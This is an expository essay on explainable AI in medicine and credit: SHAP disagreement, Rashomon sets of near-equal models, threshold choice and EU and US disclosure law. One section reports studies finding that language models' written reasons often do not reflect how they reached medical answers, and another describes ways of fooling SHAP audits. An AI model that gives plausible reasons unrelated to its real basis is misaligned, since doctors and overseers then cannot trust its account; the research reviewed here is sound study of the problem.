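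Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random background records with a few typical ones, which made reruns agree much more closely. But on the large credit dataset, the top three inputs then often differed from those SHAP found with all the training records as background. A stable explanation may therefore reflect a slightly different comparison from the one based on the full training data.

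Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generated 10,000 synthetic credit scores from a known formula with four inputs and trained five types of model on them, all with low error. Their SHAP values differed, and two of the five models reversed the order of the two least important inputs. Li takes this as evidence that no single explanation can be relied on to reflect the truth. This is a fair warning to anyone who wants to learn what drives credit scores in general, but a weaker objection to using SHAP to explain a single model, because different models should get different explanations.

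### Explanations that hide an input

Létoffé and colleagues have a more basic objection, which holds even when the software computes every credit exactly. One of their models has two yes-no inputs, A and B. If A is yes, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is no, the output is 1.5 when B is yes and −0.5 when B is no. When both inputs are yes, only a change in A could alter the output.

The average output is 0.75 with neither input known, 1 with A known, 1.25 with B known and 1 with both known. A adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its credit averages to 0, even though A determines the output. B gets all the credit, 0.25, even though it makes no difference to the output.

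The zero is correct as an account of what moved the output away from the average, but a doctor would surely read it as "A did not matter". Létoffé and colleagues propose crediting inputs for guaranteeing the output instead, which here gives all the credit to A. They compared the rankings from the two kinds of score on 11 datasets. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average ranged from 0 for images of digits to 0.84 for one decision tree, so their description of "essentially no correlation" is too strong.

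A lender can hide an input's effect through its choice of background sample. Suppose a model takes 20 points off every woman's score, and a rejected woman asks why. If half the people in the sample are men, the explanation attributes −10 points to her sex. If the sample is all women, it attributes exactly 0, because replacing "female" with "female" never changes the output. Both figures are correct, but the first is relative to all applicants and the second is relative to other women.

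An auditor who could see the sample would notice that it contained no men. *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, a 2023 paper by Laberge and colleagues, therefore deals with samples whose bias is harder to spot. LIME and SHAP feed artificial records into a model, and many of these combine values that no real person has, such as an age of 19 and 30 years of credit history. A lender could also use software that recognises such records, runs a harmless model on them and keeps the discriminatory one for real applicants. A company that has to justify its decisions to a regulator may have a strong incentive to use these methods, whereas a hospital that explains its own model to its own doctors has little.

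### Measuring whether an explanation fits

Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that one can measure how well an explanation matches the model. If the explanation is itself a simpler model, one can count how often the two models give the same output. If the explanation ranks the inputs, one can test whether changing the top-ranked inputs affects the output more than changing the bottom-ranked ones. An explanation that fails such a test need not be shown to users.

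Explanations can also be fitted to the people who use them. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, did this for a black-box model that advises BMW staff on how much the company should contribute to a customer's repair costs as a gesture of goodwill. They report that SHAP passed their checks of faithfulness and stability. They showed four explanation designs to 23 people, including 11 who used the model's advice. The favourite was a short text that ranked the inputs without showing how much each counted, although the developers had expected people to want rules.

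Participants generally agreed that the explanation increased their trust and that they would follow the advice because of it. These answers measure acceptance, which the designers of a bad model would also want. Haas and colleagues warn that more trust may lead to over-reliance. BMW funded the study and employed two of its authors. Testing whether explanations improve decisions requires experiments that count errors.

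*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as one signal among others, alongside debugging and validation. It presents a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. Agreement makes things easier for the user, but methods that agree may both be wrong.

Measured fidelity also depends on which cases are tested. Li proves that if a simplified explanation is systematically wrong for some group of cases, a shift towards that group exposes the error even if the model remains accurate. Suppose an explanation matches the model for every patient on a ward except those on dialysis, who make up 2%. Its measured fidelity is 98%. If the hospital opens a dialysis unit and their share rises to 20%, fidelity drops to 80%, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed.

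### Testing instead of explaining

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine has never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks they were right to use these drugs because they had good evidence of the effects.

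London also thinks that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene, which many had expected to protect them, but more of them developed cancer and died than in the control group. London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, as it often is in medicine, a careful test is worth more than a good explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because patients are harmed if a readable model misses more cases than a black box.

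This conflicts less with Rudin's argument than it seems to. She denies that readable models have to be less accurate in tasks like these, and where they are equally accurate, the patients London is concerned about lose nothing. The two disagree more sharply about the pneumonia case. London says the model was right about the risk of death under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs care. He would have regulators approve a model for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. He would also require far more than most people mean when they say a model has been validated. Before approval, developers would have to test the model on several datasets and in trials against existing practice, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals would then keep auditing it.

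Others have reached a similar position by criticizing the explanations themselves. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods give false reassurance about individual patients. That year, according to the trade outlet HealthExec, Boris Babic and colleagues called the supposed advantage of explanations "fool's gold". They said that the black box still makes the decision, and that the simpler function approximating it gives people the "false impression that we understand it better". *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) argues that the prevailing kinds of explanation can't guide action or reveal the actual reasons for a model's output, and so should not be a legal requirement.

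Heat maps on medical images colour the areas that influenced a model's output, but they don't show what the model detected there. A bright patch over the left lung might mean that the model detected a tumour, or that it detected a tube a surgeon inserted after the tumour had already been found. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports on a 2022 study in which Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues judged such maps "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". A doctor who takes the map as confirmation may check the scan less carefully than she would without it.

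The obvious reply to London is that a test covers only the conditions tested. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's accuracy depends on how staff record their data, which patients come in and what care they get. London is aware of this, and *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (London, 2022) discusses structural problems in medicine that affect both the records developers use to build models and the places where hospitals use them.

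A trial can miss a model's errors on patients with rare conditions, even if circumstances don't change. In a trial with 20,000 patients, a condition that affects 1 in 2,000 people will turn up about ten times. If the model is wrong about all ten, its overall error rate rises by at most 0.05 percentage points, which nobody will notice unless they think to check that group. A doctor who can read the model, or even a rough explanation of it, might see at once that it treats the condition as harmless.

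Tests can also reveal a fault too late. A trial that used the pneumonia model to choose who went home might well have exposed the asthma rule, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home and become worse. The doctors in the 1990s spotted the rule in a meeting. London would answer that they could have asked beforehand whether the records were suited to that decision, which is true, but they asked because they had seen the odd rule.

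How much a lack of explanation matters depends on how a model's output is used in patient care. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Reasons written by language models

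A language model can give its advice and its reasons in the same paragraph, without a separate explanation method. The reasons read like a colleague's, but they can be convincing even if they had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that written reasoning can misrepresent why a model chose its answer, and in 2025 Barez and colleagues cautioned against treating such text as an explanation.

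Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether the concepts language models cite for their medical answers affect those answers. They gave six models 150 questions from a medical exam benchmark and asked each for its reasoning, the clinical concepts behind it and an answer. They then removed the mention of one cited concept from the question and asked again. In one case, about a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate, a model cited both conditions but changed its answer only when the heart defect was left out of the question. Overall, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The share was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones.

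Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards, but their test can't quite show this. For the patient with 5 points under the old hospital score, age, blood pressure and recent admission all count towards the flag. Removing any one of them leaves at least 3 points, so she would still be flagged, and a perfectly accurate list of reasons would score 0%. Easy exam questions probably contain several clues that point to the same answer, which would also explain why the models scored lower on them. A fairer test would remove all the cited concepts together and check whether the answer changes.

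Chance may have pushed the results in the other direction. The least consistent model gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs, so it would sometimes have changed its answer even with nothing removed. Bolla and colleagues found that less consistent answers went with higher scores on their test, and took this to mean that consistency is a poor sign of sound reasoning, but random changes of answer could produce the same pattern. They do say that their test measures how sensitive the outputs are, not the mechanism inside the model. The six models they tested didn't include the strongest ones of 2026.

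They also had a model reword each question without changing the clinical details. The least stable of the six models tested kept its original answer only about half the time. If the wording of a question also affects the answer, an explanation that gives only clinical reasons is incomplete.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also from 2026, defends written reasons on different grounds. According to its subtitle, language models' explanations of themselves help to predict what they will do. Both findings could be true, because a list of reasons may include several that made no difference and still help a doctor guess what the model would advise for the next patient, which is what simulatability requires. The list would be much less useful for deciding whether to accept the model's advice about the current patient.

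Li tries to make the prediction depend on the stated reasons. In his system, one language model writes explanations, a second makes predictions from them, and a third revises the instructions when the explanations and predictions don't match. He reports that the system predicts customer departures, patient survival and clicks on a video platform better than existing methods. A user can at least change a written reason and see whether the prediction changes accordingly. But the model that makes the predictions is itself a black box, and a doctor would still have to test it to find out how it uses the reasons.

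## Letting users choose and adjust the model

A doctor who can read the hospital's score, or has good evidence that it works, may still have no say in what it does. A third group of researchers thinks that experts control a system only if they have real options. These options can give them process control, the power to decide how analysts build the model (for example, which inputs or training algorithm they use), or outcome control, the power to adjust or override a prediction. In practice, someone chooses the inputs first, then the model and then the threshold, all before a doctor sees a patient the system has flagged.

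In some organisations, people outside the modelling team already influence which inputs a model uses. Wang and colleagues, who built the editing tool GAM Changer, interviewed seven data scientists. One, in finance, had a legal compliance team that reviewed how a model behaved and decided which inputs to keep. Another, in healthcare, removed inputs after domain experts found that their effects made no sense. Two had to remove odd patterns, such as refusing applicants for having too little debt, because US lenders must explain refusals to applicants.

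A user who asks for a change to a model usually gets one new model back, and has to accept it or ask again. Rudin and her co-authors call this the "interaction bottleneck" in a 2024 position paper, *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models*. In their experience, users can see the flaws in a readable model, so they are rarely satisfied with the first one. The paper proposes that analysts compute all the good models of a given kind and let users pick.

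### Models that are almost equally good

The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best one. If F is the class of models (say, all points scores with up to three inputs), L(f) is the error of model f on the records, f* is the best model in the class and m is the margin, the set is

$$R(m) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + m \,\}$$

Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film that shows four different views of the same murder.

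Suppose the hospital's analysts test three scorecards on the records of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom got worse. They count each missed patient as five errors and each false alarm as one. Card A is the old score. Card B replaces age with breathing rate, and card C replaces recent admission with a blood test for lactate. All three cards flag a patient at 3 points.

| Card | Inputs and points | Missed | False alarms | Error per patient | Woman of 81 |
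|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Over 75 (2), low blood pressure (2), recent admission (1) | 30 | 130 | 0.280 | 3 points, flag |
| B | Fast breathing (2), low blood pressure (2), recent admission (1) | 32 | 124 | 0.284 | 1 point, no flag |
| C | Over 75 (2), low blood pressure (2), raised lactate (1) | 28 | 141 | 0.281 | 2 points, no flag |

If card A is the best of its kind and the margin is 0.005, all three cards belong to the set. The 81-year-old woman described earlier, recently discharged and with normal blood pressure, also has normal breathing and lactate. Whether she gets a flag depends on the card, and the records aren't enough to determine which card is right, because differences this small could easily be due to chance.

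A doctor can still have good reasons for preferring one of them. If the laboratory doesn't run lactate tests at night, card C will often lack an input, which is a reason to avoid it even though it misses the fewest patients. Iin (2025), in *VAR*, reports that model developers want to compare near-equal models on records with particular gaps. If nurses on this ward tend to guess the breathing rate instead of counting, card B will do worse in use than in testing. If the hospital objects to treating people differently because of their age, card B is the only acceptable one.

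All of these reasons concern patients in general. Wanting this woman to have a bed is a bad reason to choose card A, because the choice also changes the flags of many other patients. If the doctor knows something about this woman that the card leaves out, the doctor should override her flag rather than change the card. The whole ward also has to use the same card, because otherwise a patient's flag could change with the shift.

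Differences of this kind are common in real data. On a credit dataset, Rudin and her co-authors compared four types of model that each classified 72% to 74% of applicants correctly. They scrambled one input at a time and measured how much the error grew. Scrambling the share of available credit that people had used raised the error of a logistic regression by 23% but did not change that of a two-layer additive model. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the error of a set of boosted trees by 18% and that of the logistic regression by 2%. Staff at four lenders, each using a different one of these models, would have formed quite different ideas of what makes a borrower risky.

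### Finding all the good trees

A computer could try every card for a points score with three inputs, but decision trees soon become too numerous for that. With 20 yes-no inputs, there are 21 possible trees with at most one level of questions, 8,001 with at most two, about 941 million with at most three, and about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ with at most four.

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list the complete Rashomon set for sparse trees. It scores each tree by its error rate plus the usual penalty λ per leaf, and sets the margin as a percentage of the best score. Suppose the best tree for predicting rearrest gets 31% of cases wrong and has four leaves, with λ = 0.01. Its score is 0.35, so a 5% margin includes trees that score up to 0.3675.

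The algorithm builds trees piece by piece and discards an unfinished tree once every way of completing it would score over the ceiling. For example, an unfinished tree might have three leaves, two of which are final and together misclassify 34% of all cases. The third could still be split, but even if it ended up making no errors, the score would be at least 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, which is over the ceiling. TreeFARMS can therefore discard this tree and all the trees that could grow from it, without examining them and without losing any member of the set.

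Assuming no errors in the unfinished part of the tree is optimistic, so Xin and colleagues add the errors that no tree can avoid to the bound. If ten people have identical inputs and three of them were rearrested, every tree will be wrong about at least three of the ten. Counting these errors lets the algorithm discard bad branches sooner.

The number of trees that remain can still be enormous. On the COMPAS data from Florida, one analysis with a penalty of 0.01 and a margin of 5% produced 1,365 trees. Another, with a penalty of 0.005 and a margin of 15%, produced about 10¹², too many to store, so users would have to work with a random sample. Few analysts will know in advance which settings give a useful number of trees.

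SORTeD avoids this guess by producing the trees in order, best first (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025, *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*). It keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a question and combines the lists step by step. If the best two subtrees on the left score 0.10 and 0.40 and the best two on the right score 0.10 and 0.32, the best whole tree scores 0.20, the second 0.42 and the third 0.50. The user can stop after 100 trees and know that they are the best 100. SORTeD was also up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS at producing the same complete set. Both methods need yes-no inputs, so someone has to turn age into questions such as "over 75?" first.

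PRAXIS gains more speed by no longer guaranteeing that it will find every tree in the set. For each possible question, a quick method builds one good tree for the people who answer yes and one for those who answer no. If the two together exceed the ceiling, PRAXIS drops the question. The quick trees are not always the best, so it sometimes drops a question that would have led to a member of the set. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, tested PRAXIS on 22 datasets for which they had the exact answer. It found at least 98% of the trees on average for every dataset, and usually all of them. On a customer dataset with 472 inputs, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTeD took more than 34 hours.

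This lets analysts answer a doctor's objection during a meeting instead of a week later. The missing trees will rarely matter to someone with thousands to choose from, but they could matter to someone with an unusual requirement that only two or three trees meet. That person would have reason to run the exact search as well.

### Looking through the set

*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) arranges 1,365 decision trees, too many to read one by one, in a chart of concentric rings. The innermost ring is divided by the first question in each tree, the next by the second, and so on. The wider a segment, the more trees begin with the same questions. Users can click on a segment to see only those trees, and filter out trees that are too deep or inaccurate or that use an unwanted input. They can also open several trees side by side, bookmark the ones they like and write down why.

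The paper describes an invented data scientist, Mei, exploring the 1,365 COMPAS trees. More than half begin with a question about prior crimes, and she finds none that leave prior crimes out. She then finds 33 that use neither age nor sex, and picks one that is accurate and short enough to memorise. Without the full set, she might have assumed that leaving out age and sex would make the model much less accurate, or trained a model without them and never learned what the alternatives were. Because the example is invented, it doesn't show whether a judge or a probation officer would manage the same.

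### Editing a model by hand

GAM Changer, the tool for redrawing the curves of an additive model, lets users create models outside the set. The user selects part of a curve and flattens it, straightens it or makes it rise steadily. A side panel lists other features shared by the patients an edit affects.

The physician who removed the temperature dip from the children's sepsis model also worked on its curve for breathing rate. Above the normal range, the predicted risk went up and down for no reason the physician could see. A straight line would have removed these fluctuations, but also a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe at such rates, and they seldom need treatment for sepsis. The physician therefore chose the smallest change that would stop the risk from falling as breathing got faster. Someone without clinical training probably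 could not have known to remove the fluctuations but keep the plateau.

On the blood pressure curve, predicted risk fell again at readings far below normal, where there were few patients and many readings were probably mistakes. The physician raised that part of the curve, accepting more false alarms from faulty readings, because missing a child with sepsis would be worse.

When the team edited the pneumonia model, a machine learning researcher operated the tool and a physician advised. They raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of 5,000 sampled patients, and the model now wrongly rated two of them as likely to die. The side panel also showed that the 28 were disproportionately women, since more women live that long.

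Experienced users don't always agree on an edit. Wang and colleagues showed their seven data scientists a loan model that gave people with almost no debt a worse score than people with a little. Five thought the pattern made sense, since people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of these five still raised the score, one because they wanted it to move in only one direction as debt increased and the other because they did not want "to punish people with no debt". Another of the five left the pattern alone, and a fourth would have asked finance experts first.

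### Where to set the threshold

Once the ward has a model, someone must decide how many points should trigger a flag. Card A flags 200 of the 1,000 patients if the threshold is 3 points and 380 if it is 2.

| | No flags at all | Flag at 3 points | Flag at 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 0 | 70 | 88 |
| Missed | 100 | 30 | 12 |
| False alarms | 0 | 130 | 292 |
| All errors | 100 | 160 | 304 |

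Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 finds 18 more patients but causes 162 more false alarms, or nine for each additional patient found. It also flags every patient over 75, however healthy they are.

A system that never raises a flag would make the fewest errors, but nobody on the ward would accept it, because a missed patient may die, whereas a false alarm takes up a bed. Anyone who uses the score therefore already counts a miss as worse than a false alarm and only has to decide how much worse. If one miss is as bad as r false alarms, flagging at 3 points is better than never flagging when r is above about 1.9, and flagging at 2 points is better than flagging at 3 when r is above 9. The analysts chose r = 5, which set the threshold at 3, though they may have thought of their choice as a technical setting.

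The same ratio can be expressed as a level of risk. If p is a patient's probability of getting worse, a flag is worthwhile when p × r is greater than 1 − p, or

$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

With r = 9 the cut-off is 10%. Of the 180 patients the model flags only at the lower threshold, 18 get worse, so their average risk is also 10%. The hospital has to decide whether it would move ten such patients to closely monitored beds when, on average, one of them will get worse.

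Nobody can answer that from data about past patients, because it depends on how many beds are free, what the move does to a confused patient of 90, and how soon nurses start to ignore flags that are mostly false. The answer also differs between diseases. Wang and colleagues note that false alarms are much riskier than misses in prostate cancer screening, so the physician's preference in the sepsis case would be wrong there. The case for letting users decide is probably stronger here than for any other choice, because machine learning experts have no special authority on such questions and users can decide with a table like the one above, without understanding the algorithm.

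It is less clear which users should decide. A doctor who answers for missed patients but not for the bed budget has an incentive to prefer 2 points, and a ward manager has the opposite incentive.

### Correcting one prediction

A doctor can override a model's flag on a patient, but if she disagrees with only one step behind it, she would do better to correct that step and keep the rest. This is easy with a points score. If the blood pressure cuff was faulty, she measures again and recalculates the total. She can't do the same with a model that reads X-rays, because its inputs are thousands of pixels.

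Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, offer her something to correct. The first stage of such a model looks at the image and estimates a few things that a doctor has words for. The second stage calculates the prediction from these estimates alone. Suppose the first stage puts the probability of fluid on the lungs at 0.9 and that of an enlarged heart at 0.2, and the second stage calculates

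$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -3 + 2.5 \times \text{fluid} + 1 \times \text{heart}$$

The right-hand side adds up to −0.55, which corresponds to a risk of about 37%. The doctor recognises the shadow on the image as an old scar and sets "fluid" to 0, which lowers the sum to −2.8 and the risk to about 6%. The model has calculated this new figure itself, which would not be the case if she had subtracted a SHAP credit.

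Somebody has to label thousands of training images with the concepts, and anything not on the list of concepts can't affect the prediction, however visible it is. The concept estimates may also carry information about more than the concept itself. If the first stage has learned to give 0.9 for fluid in frail patients and 0.7 in others, the second stage can use the difference, and a doctor who types in 1 erases it without knowing it was there. The quality of the corrections also depends on the person who makes them.

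### Choosing the answer one wanted

A user who can choose among 1,365 models can pick one that serves her own interests. For example, a lender who wants to tell the regulator that refusals depend on income can look for a near-best model in which income matters most. Researchers use the term "x-hacking" for picking a model for its explanation instead of its predictions. One of Wang's participants had the same worry about editing, saying that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

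In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how much room users have to choose between models. They take all near-best models, find the input that most consistently ranks among the few most important, and calculate the share of models in which it doesn't. A value of 0.6 means that even this input is missing from the top few in 60% of the models. They compared AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that train many models automatically and return the best, on 28 datasets. H2O's near-best models disagreed more about which inputs matter, but the comparison is not quite even because memory problems forced the group to limit H2O to 20 models.

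They also claim that no manipulation of the story is possible at a value of 0, which is too strong. The value is 0 as soon as all models agree on a single input. For example, every model might rank income near the top while only half of them also rely heavily on the applicant's postcode, and the lender could still pick one that doesn't.

The defence of user choice is that developers have always had this freedom. They try out many models and keep one, and usually nobody learns what they rejected or why. TimberTrek's comments and GAM Changer's record of edits at least leave something for an auditor to read. As Rudin and her co-authors point out, the Rashomon set can also show whether a fairer model of the same accuracy exists, so people can use it to check a lender's claim that there was no alternative. These safeguards work only if users have to record their reasons and someone outside can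 see the set. A hospital could also ask doctors to write down their criteria before they look at any models, which would make it harder to justify a choice they had already made.

### Two answers for one patient

The 81-year-old woman might object to the whole procedure. If cards A and B are equally good, nothing about her explains why card B did not flag her, and she was unlucky in which card was chosen.

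Two measures from the literature, also used by Woźnica and colleagues, show how many people are in her position. Suppose the chosen card, A, gives a different result from card B for 60 of the 1,000 patients and from card C for 51, with 21 patients in both groups. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one near-best model disagrees with the chosen one, here 60 + 51 − 21 = 90 patients, or 9%. Discrepancy is the largest share whose result would change if the ward switched to one other near-best model, here 6%. Adding models to the set can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so a wide margin for counting models as near-best makes any model look arbitrary.

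Going back to a single model would not help her, because her result would depend just as much on the choice of card and nobody would know. According to Rudin and her co-authors, even the random number that starts the training can change how the final model behaves. A choice made for a reason is not arbitrary, and if the ward rejected card C because of the night laboratory, it can tell her so. But such reasons rarely leave only one model, and the ward might as well choose at random among the last few.

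A better use of the disagreement is to show it to the doctor. All three cards agree for 910 of the 1,000 patients, so she can spend her time on the other 90. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Model Multiplicity in Interactive Software Systems*, Luyten, Eerlings and colleagues favour a similar system that presents several models as "many simultaneous expert advisors". They warn that conflicting results can also confuse people and undermine their trust, and they have not yet tested the idea on users. Some loss of trust would be appropriate, though, when equally good models disagree about a patient. Agreement among the cards is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three were built from the same records.

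### Who draws up the menu

Before a doctor chooses among the cards, other people decide which inputs to collect, what kind of model to train, how to count a miss and how wide to make the margin. A margin of 0.002 instead of 0.005 would have excluded card B. A hospital that wanted a score without age would then have been told that no good one existed, and the doctor would have had no way of noticing that a card was missing.

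The existing tools mostly serve the people who prepare the set of models that users choose from. Iin designed VAR for developers, after interviews with them. Mei is a data scientist, and Luyten and colleagues say that exploring the outputs of a whole set can be daunting even for experts. But doctors could decide how heavily to penalize a miss before training starts, and with a method as fast as PRAXIS, analysts could widen the margin or add an input while the doctors are still in the room. This would bring process control closer to the literal meaning of the term, but it would take more of the doctors' time.

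Even a large set of models to choose from contains only those that fit the records well. Near-best models of the pneumonia data will tend to treat asthma as protective. A model that correctly treats asthma as a danger makes more errors on those records, so it may fall outside the margin of error allowed for the set. If it does, doctors who know that the records are misleading have to edit a model or ask for better data.

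## Duties to disclose

Doctors who edit a model or choose among several can record their reasons, but the record makes nobody accountable unless someone outside the ward reads it and can act on it. Supporters of transparency law argue that requiring decision-makers to reveal how they reached a decision lets other people question it, get mistakes corrected and penalise misconduct.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen can't order an agency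 to change anything, but parliament can take up their findings and put pressure on the minister.

Suppose a patient with 2 points gets no flag and dies overnight, and a health inspector investigates. The inspector needs to know the points, the threshold and what the doctor did. The inspector must also be able to ask why the analysts set the threshold at 3, judge whether their reason was good enough, and report to someone who can make the hospital change the threshold. If the hospital merely publishes its score on a website, nobody in particular has to examine it. Bovens therefore regards transparency as a prerequisite for accountability, not a form of it.

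He also separates accountability from participation. Doctors who help choose a scorecard influence the decision beforehand, but accountability requires someone to justify the scorecard's effects on patients afterwards.

A duty to disclose usually provides only information. Other rules have to provide a forum where someone can be held to account, and consequences that can follow. How well the duty works with these rules depends largely on who receives the information, whether that is the expert who uses the system, the person the decision affects, or the public.

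### Information for the expert user

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in credit, welfare, the courts and medicine. Under Article 13, the provider (usually the developer) must make a system transparent enough that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.

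Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard it or stop the system. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that the Act bases this requirement on the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and doesn't mention the user's autonomy. They add that oversight makes it easier to hold someone liable, since nobody can sue an AI system.

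This information lets the doctor account for her own decisions, but it doesn't make her a forum that can judge the developer. If the instructions say that the score is unreliable for patients under 40, she can ignore a flag on a man of 35, and if she follows it, an inspector can ask her why. But only the authorities that enforce the Act can make the company explain why it collected so few records of young patients.

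US law instead offers developers an incentive. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), non-binding guidance of 29 January 2026 that replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Exempt software must work with medical information but must not process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing her judgement. It must also let her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

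For this last criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the general approach, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient values. These recommendations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". The general approach can be machine learning, so a black box can in principle qualify if doctors are told what data it is based on and how well it performed. But the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned developers that the more of a black box their software is to doctors, the more likely the FDA is to treat it as a device. Another commentary, *A Relaxing 2026?* (Mondaq, 2026), describes the January revision as a softening, because the summary now only has to be sufficient for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation.

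The hospital's points score would probably fail this test even though anyone can read it. The FDA doesn't accept that software for urgent decisions meets the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The hospital's score closely resembles the 24-hour version, because it predicts who will get worse overnight. A doctor could check the score's three facts in seconds, so the argument about time fits it badly, but the FDA applies the rule to urgent decisions however simple the software is.

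The exemption also changes who judges the software. The FDA can demand evidence about a device and act against its manufacturer. If the software is exempt, the review is left to each doctor, who can reject a recommendation but has no power over the company that wrote the software. The criterion protects doctors from having to trust the software blindly, but it also removes the only body that could hold the developer to account before a patient is harmed. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, so the rules for those devices may still change.

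### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to the person affected and places duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Controllers may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

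Much therefore depends on whether an automated decision was made, and by whom. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. According to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

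The German court saw that she might have no one to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the logic if it took no decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it had only the score. The EU court closed this gap by counting a score as a decision in itself when lenders draw "strongly" on it. *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* (Law360) quotes the court's reasoning that there would be "a risk of circumventing" Article 22 if a score were only a preparatory step.

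*Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (Bristows) explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. This matters as much for enforcement as the first part of the ruling, because an applicant who has never heard of SCHUFA is still protected. Credit scoring is still allowed if one of the exceptions applies, and the court returned the case to the Wiesbaden court (Michalsons) to decide whether German law provides a valid one.

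The court gave no percentage for "strongly", so it is unclear how the ruling applies to a lender that refuses 60 of every 100 applicants with a poor score. Evidence about procedure can help in such cases. *Humans in the lead* (Shoosmiths, 2026), a legal report for London's councils, lists what persuaded an Austrian court that a process was not solely automated. The organisation in that case trained its advisers to make independent assessments, routinely scrutinised results, kept records and discussed outcomes with the people concerned, who could also obtain an independent review.

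A controller can use the same line to escape the duty to explain. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, warns that an organisation may add a nominal reviewer, decide that Article 22 no longer applies and tell nobody about the software. The person affected then has little chance of finding out that the reviewer does nothing, because the organisation withholds the information she would need. Levitina proposes that people always be told about automated processing and how much of the decision a human made. That would also help the patient whose doctor did weigh the flag.

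### What a meaningful explanation contains

SCHUFA settled who has to explain a score, but not how much they have to explain. The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

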